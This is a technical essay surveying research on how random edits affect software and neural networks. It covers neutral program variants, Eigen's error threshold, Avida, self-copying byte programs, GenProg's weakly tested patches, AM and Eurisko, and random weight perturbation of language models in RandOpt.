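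Only 3% of the fixes changed the line that contained the bug, and 88% were more than five lines away. These edits changed some other part of the program so that the bug no longer had an effect. A programmer might well prefer to correct the faulty line. Each bug also had only one test, so a "fix" is a variant that passed that test and all the old ones but could still go wrong on other inputs.

### Gentler and harsher edits

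Edits that reuse whole statements are much less likely to break a program than arbitrary changes to its text. For example, the line `if b > m:` in `largest` has 13 characters, including its four-space indent. Deleting any one of 11 of them stops Python from running the file. Deleting either of the other two, the spaces around `>`, makes no difference.

Deleting the whole `if` statement, including the line under it, gives a program that runs but returns the wrong answer when `b` is the largest number. Because the program runs, a test can compare its behaviour with the original's.

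Petke's team found the same pattern on a larger scale. Edits to lines of text passed the tests only about a third as often as edits to statements. A line of Java may contain half a statement or a single bracket, so moving it often leaves code that doesn't compile. Among statement edits, deletions passed most often, with a median pass rate of 30.2%, compared with 23.6% for swaps. The team point out that deletions may pass so often because the test suites are inadequate. An edit that deletes an untested feature can still pass, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that deletions do less harm.

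The share of neutral edits depends even on the details of the editing tool. In his doctoral dissertation, *Neutral Networks of Real-World Programs and their Application to Automated Software Evolution*, Schulte compared two tools that edit C source code with the same three operators. On the same four sorting programs, about 21% of edits were neutral with one tool and about 3% with the other. He thought the lower figure was probably due to the second tool's immaturity. His team had already acknowledged that a competent programmer could probably design operators to give any level of robustness.

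A percentage of neutral edits therefore means little unless we know which operator made the edits. Dijkstra's example was a change to a single bit, which is very different from copying a complete statement. This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between him and Schulte's team. The rest arises because Dijkstra was describing what an edit can do, while Schulte's team measured what edits usually do.

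### Loud and silent failures

The 63% of edits that failed in the main study varied in how dangerous they were. A loud failure stops the program or produces an obvious error, so even a crude test detects it. Silent failures are more dangerous because the program keeps running with wrong results, and nobody notices unless they check the affected results.

In his dissertation, Schulte scored edited sorting programs by how many of ten test lists they sorted correctly. The scores had two peaks, one for variants that failed completely and one for neutral variants. This pattern fits well with Marvin Minsky's 1961 guess that a small change usually makes either no difference or a large one. It may also help explain why the share of neutral edits varied so little between well-tested and poorly tested programs. If most broken variants can't sort anything, almost any test will reject them.

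The variants between the peaks are the most likely to cause trouble, because they work well enough to pass an incomplete test suite. The version of `largest` that ignores `c`, for example, could run for a long time before anyone noticed the error.

In larger systems, a small error can do more damage if the program keeps running. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two ways of planting faults in OpenStack, a widely used system for running cloud services. One used a tool that makes small changes by fixed rules, and the other used language models, which often made broader changes. The broader changes more often stayed in one component or disrupted the whole system. After the small changes, the system more often kept running, which gave inconsistent data time to spread between components. These faults were planted deliberately, but inconsistent data can spread in the same way after a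 random edit.

A crash is therefore often the easier outcome, because it identifies the bad edit immediately and a program that can't start can't corrupt anything else. Langdon makes the related point that in failed disruption propagation, the loss of information that protects a program from errors also hides them from its tests. An error that fades out before reaching the output in every test may still reach it on a customer's input.

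### Neutral networks and flat landscapes

When a neutral edit produces a program that has neutral edits of its own, the working versions form a chain. A neutral network is a set of programs with the same fitness, in which a series of single edits can turn any member into any other without leaving the set. Every program in the network still passes its tests. The network is a plateau in the fitness landscape described in the previous section.

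These networks can be very large because each program has so many neighbours. A program with 1,000 statements allows 1,000 deletions, about 500,000 swaps and about a million copies of one statement to another position. If only a tenth of these edits were neutral, the program would have about 150,000 working neighbours. Schulte's team moved a sorting program along such a network by making 250 neutral edits to it.

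Its variants also became more robust to edits as they diverged from the original. The process kept the first 100 neutral variants found at each step, and programs that edits rarely break are likely to produce neutral variants sooner. It therefore favoured robust programs without selecting for robustness directly. Some of the increase came with extra instructions that did nothing useful. When the team rejected any variant longer than the original, robustness still rose, but only slightly.

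A large neutral network makes a program easy to change without breaking it, but doesn't make it easy to improve. Every program on the network gets the same test score, so the scores don't show whether a change is a step toward an improvement.

When an improvement takes several edits and only the last one raises the score, the odds against making them all at once multiply, as they did for several bugs. A system that keeps neutral edits should usually do better, because it can make the first edit long before the second. But it also keeps useless edits, which may undo the first one or interfere with the next.

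Neutral edits can still help a search in the long run. After many of them, a program has different neighbours from the original, and some of these may be improvements that no single edit to the original could reach. Biologists think populations benefit in this way by spreading out over neutral networks, although very large networks can slow evolution down. Schulte's dissertation takes the mostly optimistic view that neutral networks help automated software improvement in the same way.

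Langdon puts more weight on the difficulty of improving software with random edits. In his programs, the tests usually couldn't detect the effect of an edit, good or bad, if it was more than five to seven levels below the output. He suggests either limiting how deep the edits go or testing closer to where they are made. With deep edits and tests only at the output, most of a large program would be safe from random changes but almost impossible to improve with them.

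## What random edits can achieve when a test selects among them

A system that makes random edits and keeps all of them soon stops working. Schulte and colleagues found that an average of 36.8% of edits were neutral. At that rate, and if each edit's effect is independent of the others, the chance that a program still passes its tests after ten edits is 0.368^10, or about 1 in 22,000.

If the system discards each failing edit before trying another, it needs 2.7 tries on average to find a neutral edit, so it can collect ten in about 27 tries.

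### Keeping every edit

The figure of 1 in 22,000 is only a rough estimate, because edits to the same program interact. In the version of `largest` that compares `c` with `m` twice, deleting either comparison is neutral, but deleting both makes the function ignore `c`. A second edit can also repair the damage done by the first, for example by updating the calls to a function the first one renamed.

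Between 2% and 6% of Petke's five-edit sequences passed, so edits seem, on balance, to do less damage together than they would if their effects were independent. If the next five edits did as much damage as the first five, between 1 in 280 and 1 in 2,500 ten-edit sequences would pass. That is much better than the 1 in 22,000 expected under independence, but still far too few for a system that has to keep running.

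Mutations also interact in digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves inside a simulation. *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999) reports experiments with millions of single and multiple mutations. Interactions were common, and the organisms usually kept more of their fitness than multiplying the separate effects would suggest. But in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami let such programs adapt to a high mutation rate, and the effects of different mutations became independent on average. Up to 30% of mutations also became neutral in many cases.

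Biologists sometimes remove selection deliberately. *Genome dynamics during experimental evolution* (Barrick and Lenski, 2013) describes mutation-accumulation experiments, in which researchers repeatedly restart a population from one or a few individuals, so that nonlethal mutations build up with little or no selection. The closest case in software is a single copy of a program that keeps any edit that leaves it able to run.

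### The error threshold

Selection can act on a population of copies, but the population can still lose a good program if copying errors are too frequent. In 1971, Manfred Eigen worked out the limit on the error rate for long genomes.

Suppose a working program has L instructions, and each has a probability u of changing when the program makes a copy of itself. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − u)^L. Suppose also that the working program makes σ copies for every one that an average faulty program makes. In each round, the number of working programs then changes by a factor of σ(1 − u)^L relative to the faulty ones. The working program persists only if

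σ(1 − u)^L > 1.

With L = 1,000 instructions and an error rate of u = 0.001 per instruction, a copy contains one error on average, and about 36.8% of copies contain none. (This figure matches Schulte's average only by coincidence.) The working program therefore has to copy itself more than 1/0.368, or about 2.7, times as fast as the faulty ones. At the same error rate, that ratio rises to about 7.4 for a program of 2,000 instructions and about 149 for one of 5,000.

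For a fixed advantage, a program five times as long needs an error rate about five times lower. Eigen and Peter Schuster stated this in 1977 as a limit on the length of anything that copies itself. *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* (Altenberg, 2019) quotes their description of the limit as "inversely proportional to the average error rate per symbol". The relation assumes a simple fitness landscape, in which one sequence is good and all others are equally poor, and it may not hold on other landscapes.

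Working programs can also be scarce well before the threshold. In the same simple model, their share of the population settles at (σ(1 − u)^L − 1)/(σ − 1). With 1,000 instructions, an error rate of 0.001 and an advantage of σ = 4, that share is only about 16%, even though σ is well above 2.7.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains the threshold with two types. In one example, the better type makes three copies per round and the poorer type makes two, but the better type's copies are twice as likely to be faulty. When half of the better type's copies and a quarter of the poorer type's are faulty, each type produces 1.5 good copies. If errors become any more frequent, the poorer type takes over because fewer of its copies are faulty. The population need not die out, so Bull and colleagues distinguish this "error catastrophe" from extinction. The software equivalent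 would be a set of programs that all still run and copy themselves but do the original job less well.

Neutral errors make the limit less strict. If 36.8% of the errors in the 1,000-instruction program did no harm, the required advantage would fall from 2.7 to about 1.9. Errors that restore the working program make the threshold less sharp, because the program can reappear after it is lost. In a small population, chance can eliminate the best version even when the error rate is below the threshold. Geneticists call the repeated loss of the best remaining version Muller's ratchet.

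All of this assumes that the good program survives only through error-prone copies of itself. A system that stores an exact copy of the version in use and edits a duplicate can't lose the original this way. If a hundred changes ruin the duplicate, the system can start again from the stored copy. It still needs tests that can recognise a better version.

### How Avida evolved a complex function

The best evidence that random edits can build something complicated comes from Avida, a platform for digital organisms. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to test whether random mutation and selection could produce EQU, a function that compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ.

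Avida's programs can use 26 different instructions. The only logical one is nand, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nand operations, along with instructions that fetch inputs, move values and output the answer. The shortest EQU program the team could write had 19 instructions. A random sequence of 19 instructions would match a particular sequence about once in 7.7 × 10^26 draws, although many other sequences also perform EQU.

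Each population began with 3,600 identical organisms. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. Each instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing to another when copied, and each new copy of the program had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one, so the ancestor averaged 0.225 mutations per copy. Each new organism replaced an existing one, so programs that copied themselves faster crowded out the rest.

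An organism ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions. The two simplest doubled its speed, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the simplest function. The team then changed which functions increased an organism's speed.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
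| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million where all nine functions earned a reward. Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10^70 possible programs of the ancestor's length.

The team anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. This is fair as biology, but an engineer copying the method has to supply the rewards for those simpler functions. The engineer doesn't need to know in advance which steps will lead to the target. At least one population evolved EQU under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of the simpler functions, so no single one of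 them was essential.

Selection also raises the share of beneficial mutations in successful lineages, because most harmful mutations die out with their carriers. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or neutral, and only a small fraction are beneficial. In the population that Lenski's team studied most closely, 111 steps led from the ancestor to the first organism that performed EQU. Of these, 45 (41%) were beneficial, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

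The last mutation before EQU appeared was harmful, destroying the organism's ability to perform NAND and cutting its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that version of the program. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the team reversed the harmful mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU. In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation just before it was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

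A rule that accepts only improvements would have blocked these three routes, though a population might have found others. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (2013) tested the general point with digital organisms. Populations that could not have harmful mutations ended up less fit in the long run than populations that could. A large population can tolerate such detours because one weakened organism has almost no effect on it. A single system in daily use would have to work badly for a while, with no assurance that the next edit would make up for it.

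Avida also operated well inside the error threshold. About 80% of the ancestor's copies were perfect, so a 1.26-fold advantage was enough to preserve a program of that length. Even the longest of the 23 programs that first performed EQU, at 356 instructions, required only about a 2.7-fold advantage, far less than the 32-fold increase in running speed that EQU provided.

The experiment shows that random edits can build a function from parts that earlier edits produced for other functions. In the closely studied population, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do it, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. But EQU is a much smaller task than most of what software does. Avida's language was also designed to withstand mutation better than ordinary machine code, so the success rate doesn't apply to a web server.

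### Random programs that start copying themselves

Lenski's team began with a program that could already copy itself, whereas the experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random bytes and no measure of fitness. The 2024 experiment is also one of the few in which programs modify themselves instead of being edited by an outside tool.

The main setup had 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move two pointers, raise or lower a value, copy a byte, and loop. In each round, called an epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program, then split the pair and returned both halves to the pool. Because code and data shared the same space, a running program could overwrite itself and its partner.

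In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners took over the pool within 16,000 epochs. Takeovers were about as common when the team turned off the low rate of random mutation used in those runs. When the team also fixed in advance which programs would meet, about half of the runs had a takeover. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 epochs, so few of the self-copying programs can have been present from the start. The team concluded that they arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

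A follow-up by some of the same researchers has weakened that conclusion. In 2024 the team could recognise self-copying programs only once they had taken over. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested programs directly by checking whether they still reproduced themselves after several rounds of copying next to random bytes. This let the team compare how many programs different methods had to produce before one copied itself. They used a variant of the original language, so the counts don't apply directly to the 2024 runs.

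| How new programs arise | Programs tested per self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs and overwrite each other | 5 million |
| Every byte is redrawn, with all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Every byte is redrawn, and half are instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |
| 1 byte in 50 is redrawn, with all values equally likely | 200 million |
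| 1 byte in 50 is redrawn, and half are instructions or 64 | 520,000 |

With the best mixture of bytes, drawing whole programs at random needed about a fiftieth as many tries as letting programs modify each other. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction isn't an unusually powerful way to find self-copying programs. That seems right, but the draws, though still random, came from a mixture chosen with some human knowledge of the task. They added the value 64 because it helps to set the two pointers 64 bytes apart, which is exactly the distance from one program to its partner. With all byte values equally likely, random drawing took about six times as many programs as interaction did.

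Small changes also took longer than complete redraws, by a factor of five to seven, probably for the same reason as in Friedberg's machine.

Mutation alone can produce a self-copying program but can't spread it, because each program in that experiment changes separately. Once programs can overwrite each other, a self-copying program becomes more common by copying itself, without any test suite. This process selects only for copying. In Tierra, Ray's earlier world of self-copying programs, it led to "parasites" that exploited other programs' ability to copy. Neither system favours programs that perform useful tasks for people.

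Selection also could not begin until a program that copied itself existed. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest self-copying program the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by chance, even after billions of executions. The team then made a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but no self-copier arose there either. When they put a ready-made one into the pool, its descendants often took over quickly. In a version of the language Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost all of 1,000 runs.

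### GenProg and patches that only seemed to work

Between 2009 and 2012, researchers used GenProg to apply random edits and selection to a practical job, repairing bugs in large C programs. Unlike Avida and the pools of random bytes, these programs had to work for users. GenProg used genetic programming, making variants of a faulty program by rearranging and deleting code and favouring the ones that passed more tests. A patch counted as a repair if the program then passed the whole test suite, including at least one test that had exposed the bug.

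The reported results included repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) later checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches examined gave the right output even on the inputs in the original test suite. The patches had passed because some of the tests checked only that the program finished with an exit code of 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong. `largest` could pass such a test every time even if it consisted of the single line `return a`.

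That left 18 bugs with patches that did pass. Qi and colleagues judged that GenProg had produced a correct patch for only 2 of them. Of the full set of 105 bugs, 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to the software, but excluding them only raises the share correctly patched from about 2% to 3%.

Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on the test inputs, 104 had the same effect as a single deletion or a single added statement that ended a function or the program early. If a feature crashes on one test and no other test uses it, deleting the feature makes every test pass. Some patches from GenProg and two similar systems also removed safety checks, which opened new security holes.

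To see how much the random search had contributed, the team built Kali, a system that only removed functionality. Kali found correct patches for 3 bugs, compared with GenProg's 2, and patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with GenProg's 18. So GenProg's more elaborate search had no advantage over systematic deletion on these bugs.

When Qi and colleagues corrected the checks, added tests that exposed the faulty patches, and ran GenProg again on those bugs, it produced no patches. One of their two explanations is that GenProg's edits couldn't produce a correct patch. The edits available to another repair system, SPR, included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

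The other explanation is that the score did not guide the search. GenProg measured fitness by the number of tests passed, and for most of the bugs only one test failed. The faulty program was therefore one point short of a perfect score, with no scores in between. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU had the same problem. RSRepair, which made random edits without the evolutionary search, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg did.

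These results are also a reason for caution about the repairs among Schulte's neutral variants, because GenProg's patches nominally met a similar standard and most were wrong.

Newer program repair systems have superseded GenProg. By 2015, a system called Prophet had produced correct patches for 14 of the same bugs. It learned which candidate patches to try first from patches that people had written for other projects. Coding agents built on language models have since taken over much of this work, and they also choose their edits rather than making them at random.

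### What selection needs

Random edits need many trials to succeed. In the Avida populations that earned all nine rewards, there was about one success for every 27 million programs tested. If each test took a minute, as it easily can for a large program, that would be about 50 years of computing. Many computers could share the work, but someone would still have to pay for it. Avida could run so many trials because its programs were tiny and testing them only meant letting them run.

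The copies also have to be disposable. A harmful mutation in Avida affected one organism among 3,600, and another organism soon replaced it. If a system edits its only working copy, one bad edit can end the search, because it may break the code that would have undone the damage. Even with a backup, restoring the program doesn't undo what the edited version may have done while it ran, such as deleting a customer's files or sending messages.

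The score should also rise before the job is finished. Arnold's plan does this with separate tests for each part, and Avida does it by rewarding simpler functions. But an edit can earn any partial reward without bringing the program closer to the goal, as the edit to `return a` did in the faulty `largest`.

Finally, the test must rarely accept bad edits, especially when real improvements are rare. Suppose 1 random edit in 10,000 repairs a bug properly, while 1 in 100 passes the tests without repairing it. The system will accept about 100 bad patches for every good one, and running it longer will produce more of both in the same ratio. For even half of the accepted patches to be good, the tests would have to let through only 1 bad edit in 10,000.

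It is difficult to meet all of these requirements at once. A search that depends on millions of trials favors fast tests, and checking only the exit code is about the fastest test possible. Thorough tests catch more bad edits but take longer, so fewer trials can run in the same time. Better proposals reduce this conflict, because a system that finds a good edit in 20 tries can test each one far more carefully than a system that needs 20 million.

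## How the form of a program decides what random changes do to it

Deleting a single character from `largest` is more likely to stop it from running than deleting a whole statement. More generally, the harm from a random change depends on how changes to a program's written form affect its behaviour.

### Characters, trees and numbers

Only a tiny share of possible character strings are valid Python, so most random character changes produce text that isn't a valid program. Editing the program's syntax tree, the structure a compiler builds from the text, avoids this problem. In this tree, the comparison `b > m` is a node with `b` and `m` as its branches. Replacing a branch with another of the same kind always gives a grammatical program, but the program may still be wrong. For example, an edit could change `b > m` to `b < m`.

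An edit to a number can also have a small effect. Suppose the first comparison in `largest` were `w * b > m`, with the weight `w` equal to 1. For positive inputs, changing `w` to 1.01 causes a mistake only if `b` is less than about 1% smaller than `m`. If the two largest inputs are 201 and 200, the function might return 200, which is only slightly wrong. Changing `w` to 1.005 instead roughly halves the range of inputs that go wrong. A change from `>` to `<` can't be scaled down in this way.

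A neural network consists mostly of such weights. It multiplies its inputs by them, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. Any ordinary number is a legal weight, so a random change can't cause a syntax error. But many layers can magnify a small change, so we can't tell how much harm it will do without measuring it.

### AM and its short definitions

The idea that the written form matters this much comes largely from AM, a 1976 program that edited mathematical definitions. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM started with simple set theory concepts and defined new ones, using 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) to decide what was worth trying. In an hour, it rediscovered hundreds of known concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

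AM stored its concepts as short pieces of Lisp code. It made new concepts by altering that code, for instance by combining two functions or removing an argument from one. AM used heuristics to choose what to work on, so its edits were partly directed, but the edits themselves were general-purpose changes to Lisp code.

The following Python function shows how such a change can produce a new mathematical idea. It tests whether two lists are equal.

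```python
def equal(x, y):
    if not x or not y:
        return not x and not y
    return x[0] == y[0] and equal(x[1:], y[1:])
```

Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of the lists are equal. Deleting `x[0] == y[0] and` from the last line removes the comparison between items, so the function only checks whether the lists have the same length.

AM took the same step. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) explains that AM derived its notion of equal size by generalising a definition of equality. A rule named CANONIZE then looked for a standard form for lists, such that two lists had the same size exactly when their standard forms were equal. It found one by replacing every item with the symbol T, so any list of three items became T, T, T. Lenat named these lists "Numbers". Joining a list of two Ts to a list of three gives a list of five, so joining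 lists also works as addition.

According to Haase, multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting point, and the operation that finds a number's divisors was five. An exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Useful mathematics was therefore unusually common within a few edits of AM's first definitions.

### Why the same edits failed on heuristics

AM eventually ran out of good ideas because its heuristics didn't suit the new subjects it reached. The obvious remedy was to let the program develop new heuristics the way it developed mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, report that this was much harder than expected, and that the difficulty helped explain why AM had worked.

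Their explanation is that Lisp's designer built it on mathematical foundations, so a small change to a short recursive definition tends to give another meaningful mathematical definition. Haase calls this close match between form and meaning the "tightness" of a representation.

Lisp is not close to heuristics in this way. A heuristic took up a large block of Lisp code, and a small change to the code rarely produced a small change in the heuristic's advice. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* that when the operators that had worked on mathematics altered useful heuristics, the new rules were almost always useless and often worse than useless. The language and the operators were the same as before, so this failure is better evidence for the explanation than AM's success.

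For AM's successor, Eurisko, Lenat therefore developed a new language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. One rule, for example, split a task list more than four times as long as the average into about three shorter lists. If the number of pieces has its own slot, changing "three" to "two" gives another sensible rule. Lenat reported that simple edits in the new language usually produced meaningful variants.

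Eurisko's best-known success was in a wargame called *Traveller*, in which players designed fleets of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat's team had never played the game before the first tournament, but they had added 146 concepts to the program by hand, and Eurisko tested its designs in simulated battles. The victories are therefore evidence for edits made in a well-chosen language and guided by both heuristics and selection, and they provide little evidence about random edits alone.

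Lenat also represented Eurisko's control code in the new language, so that the program could improve how it chose and carried out tasks. But he reports that Eurisko's changes to that code "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed partly to the program's poor mastery of programming.

### How good the evidence from AM is

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that artificial intelligence researchers built impressive programs without always stating the theory behind them clearly. They used AM as an example, saying that its techniques remained obscure despite its performance. This makes it hard to tell how much of AM's success came from Lisp, from the heuristics and from Lenat.

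CANONIZE illustrates the difficulty. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), Haase points out that AM used the rule only once, to get from lists to numbers. The rule recognised only a handful of simple changes to lists, and it was Lenat who saw that the lists of Ts could stand for numbers. Lenat considered whether AM's heuristics merely encoded known mathematics, but he strongly believed that they did not.

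Haase accepted Lenat and Brown's explanation but thought it incomplete. A program that builds on its own discoveries must be able to vary each new concept usefully as easily as it varied the old ones. CANONIZE did not meet this requirement, because the lists of identical symbols it produced had no structure for the rule to work on again. So a program can lose tightness as it changes, even if the language stays the same.

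The evidence for this explanation comes mainly from Lenat's account of his own programs, and it is much weaker than the evidence from counts of edits to C and Java code. Still, the failure with heuristics is hard to explain if the representation made no difference.

### Random changes to a trained network

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random changes help a pretrained language model. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They added a separate random number to each weight, drawing the numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.005.

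If θ stands for the original weights, ε for the random changes and s for the score on a task, the "solution density" is

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

This is the probability that the changed model scores at least m higher than the original. When m is 0, it includes changes that leave the score the same as well as those that improve it.

Gan and Isola made 500 changed copies of each model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of copies that did at least as well as the original rose from zero for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The share of copies that beat the original by at least five percentage points also rose with model size.

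These rates are remarkable because each change altered every weight in the model, whereas few of the Java programs in Petke's study survived even five edits. But the Java programs already passed their tests and could not improve, while the models still got many questions wrong. Gan and Isola found that the small models were at local peaks of the fitness landscape, while the larger ones were in valleys with many higher points nearby.

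Even so, under Fisher's model, random moves of this size would almost never bring improvements if all 32 billion weights mattered independently. Gan and Isola discuss one possible explanation, which is that only a few directions of change have much effect on a given task, so most of the noise makes no difference.

### RandOpt

Gan and Isola then turned random changes into a method for improving a model, called RandOpt. In their main tests, it worked as follows.

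1. Make 5,000 copies of the original model, each with its own random noise, at one of three noise levels from 0.001 to 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 practice examples and keep the best 50.
3. For each new question, let the 50 copies answer and take the most common answer.

The following scores, in per cent, are for versions of the models that their developers had also trained to follow instructions.

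| Model | Countdown, original | Countdown, RandOpt | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 8.4 | 39.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 52.7 | 58.8 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 87.1 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 64.8 | 85.0 | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, brought the OLMo model to 68.5% on Countdown with the same training compute. That comparison favours RandOpt, which took a vote over 50 answers per question, while GRPO used only one answer. When GRPO also used a vote, it reached about 79%.

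Part of the improvement came from corrected formatting rather than better reasoning. Gan and Isola broke down the GSM8K results for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model under a strict answer checker. Questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format accounted for 19.0 percentage points of the improvement, and questions it had answered incorrectly accounted for another 12.3.

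The changed copies were also specialists. When Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, the changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others. Their measure of specialization, one minus the average correlation between tasks in how the copies ranked, increased with model size. A change that improves an agent's arithmetic might therefore worsen the code it writes, and an arithmetic test alone wouldn't detect that.

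RandOpt did not improve GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights. Its results on Countdown stayed near zero for networks without pretraining, whatever their size. Among the models that did improve, the best single copy gained much less than the vote of 50 copies.

Each of the 5,000 copies also started from the original weights. A system that kept every change would apply each new one to the result of the last, so the noise would build up. After 100 independent changes, the total noise on each weight would have ten times the standard deviation of a single change. The 64% figure for GSM8K is not evidence that a model would still work after that.

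### What explains the gains

Later papers confirm the gains but give different explanations for them. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then tested how much of the network they needed to change. On Countdown, the OLMo model scored 66.6% without changes and 90.8% with noise in all its weights. Adding noise to any single component of the model's first layer block produced at least 85% of that gain.

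Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged and added noise to the model's output scores instead. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and in these tests it picked the highest. Each "copy" added its own set of random numbers to these scores, the same set at every step, which gave it a fixed bias toward some tokens over others. With selection and voting as before, the OLMo model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3% to 81.3%. Noise in all the weights gave 74.7% for the same number of copies. In a larger comparison, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did better on three.

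For the OLMo model on Countdown, even selection was unnecessary. Voting among varied answers from the unchanged model scored 92.1%, slightly more than RandOpt's 91.7% in the same comparison. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting without weight changes, perhaps because they sampled the answers differently. Selection helped more with weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too unreliable for a vote.

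Dufour and colleagues conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can explain the gains without any special experts near the original weights. This is convincing for RandOpt's scores, but selection and voting can't explain the solution density, because Gan and Isola measured single copies before either step. Dufour and colleagues also tested whether weight noise acts mainly by shifting the token scores in proportion to the noise. That approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice at a noise level of 0.001, but only 47.2% at 0.004. It would be even less accurate at 0.005, the level used for the density measurements. Their largest models had 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion.

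Selection could also make a model look better than it was. On a chemistry task with ten reaction classes, Dufour and colleagues found that weight noise raised a small Qwen model's score to 24.9%, well above the score from voting alone. But the selected copies gave the most common class for 76% of the examples, and always giving that class would have scored 31.9%.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer an explanation in which structure in the weights may matter more. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, they argue that a pretrained model already has the abilities that many tasks need, and that adapting it mostly means pushing it into a state where it uses them. In tests on 18 models and 17 tasks, they trained one fixed set of numbers for each layer and added it to the model's internal values for every input. This raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same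 as a standard training method that adjusts roughly 100 times as many numbers.

On this account, a random change helps if it pushes the model into the right region, which is more likely when the region is wide. Gröger and colleagues tested this on nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a letter cipher. Random search found an improvement in 17% of the cases with the widest regions and in none of those with the narrowest. The trend fits the explanation, but the search still failed in most cases with the widest regions.

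They also repeated the search on GSM8K, with 300 random changes per model. In 12 of the 18 models, at least one change produced a lasting improvement. But on average only about a fifth of the 20 best copies still beat the original on new questions, so most of them had reached the top 20 through luck in the first test.

Voting among 50 copies also doesn't produce a single improved model. When Dufour and colleagues averaged copies into a single OLMo model, its Countdown score rose only from 66.6% to 68.4%, and its MATH-500 score fell slightly. Gan and Isola had more success when they trained the original 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on answers from its 50 best copies. Its GSM8K score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the vote's 76.4%. That training used gradient descent, so the final change to the weights was directed.

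### The representation and the starting point

Whether random changes break a system therefore depends on how the system is represented and where the changes start. Gan and Isola varied the starting point in a small experiment with a network that predicted the next value of a curve. Before training, none of the random weight changes they tried made the network predict a straight line well. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, some changes greatly improved its predictions of the line. After training on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, so there was almost no room for improvement.

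The edit operator also matters for weights. Gan and Isola used a 16-bit number format in which flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 3.4 × 10^36. Both edits change one bit, but the second is as drastic as the changes Dijkstra had in mind. Researchers can also vary the size of the noise across the network. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) keeps RandOpt's selection and voting but replaces its single noise level with one suited to each group of weights.

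In an AI agent, the weights are in the language model. The scaffold, which sends the model its instructions, runs its tools and reads its answers, is ordinary code. So is the software that performs the model's calculations. Prompts and stored memories are text, which no compiler checks. Settings such as a time limit are often single numbers.

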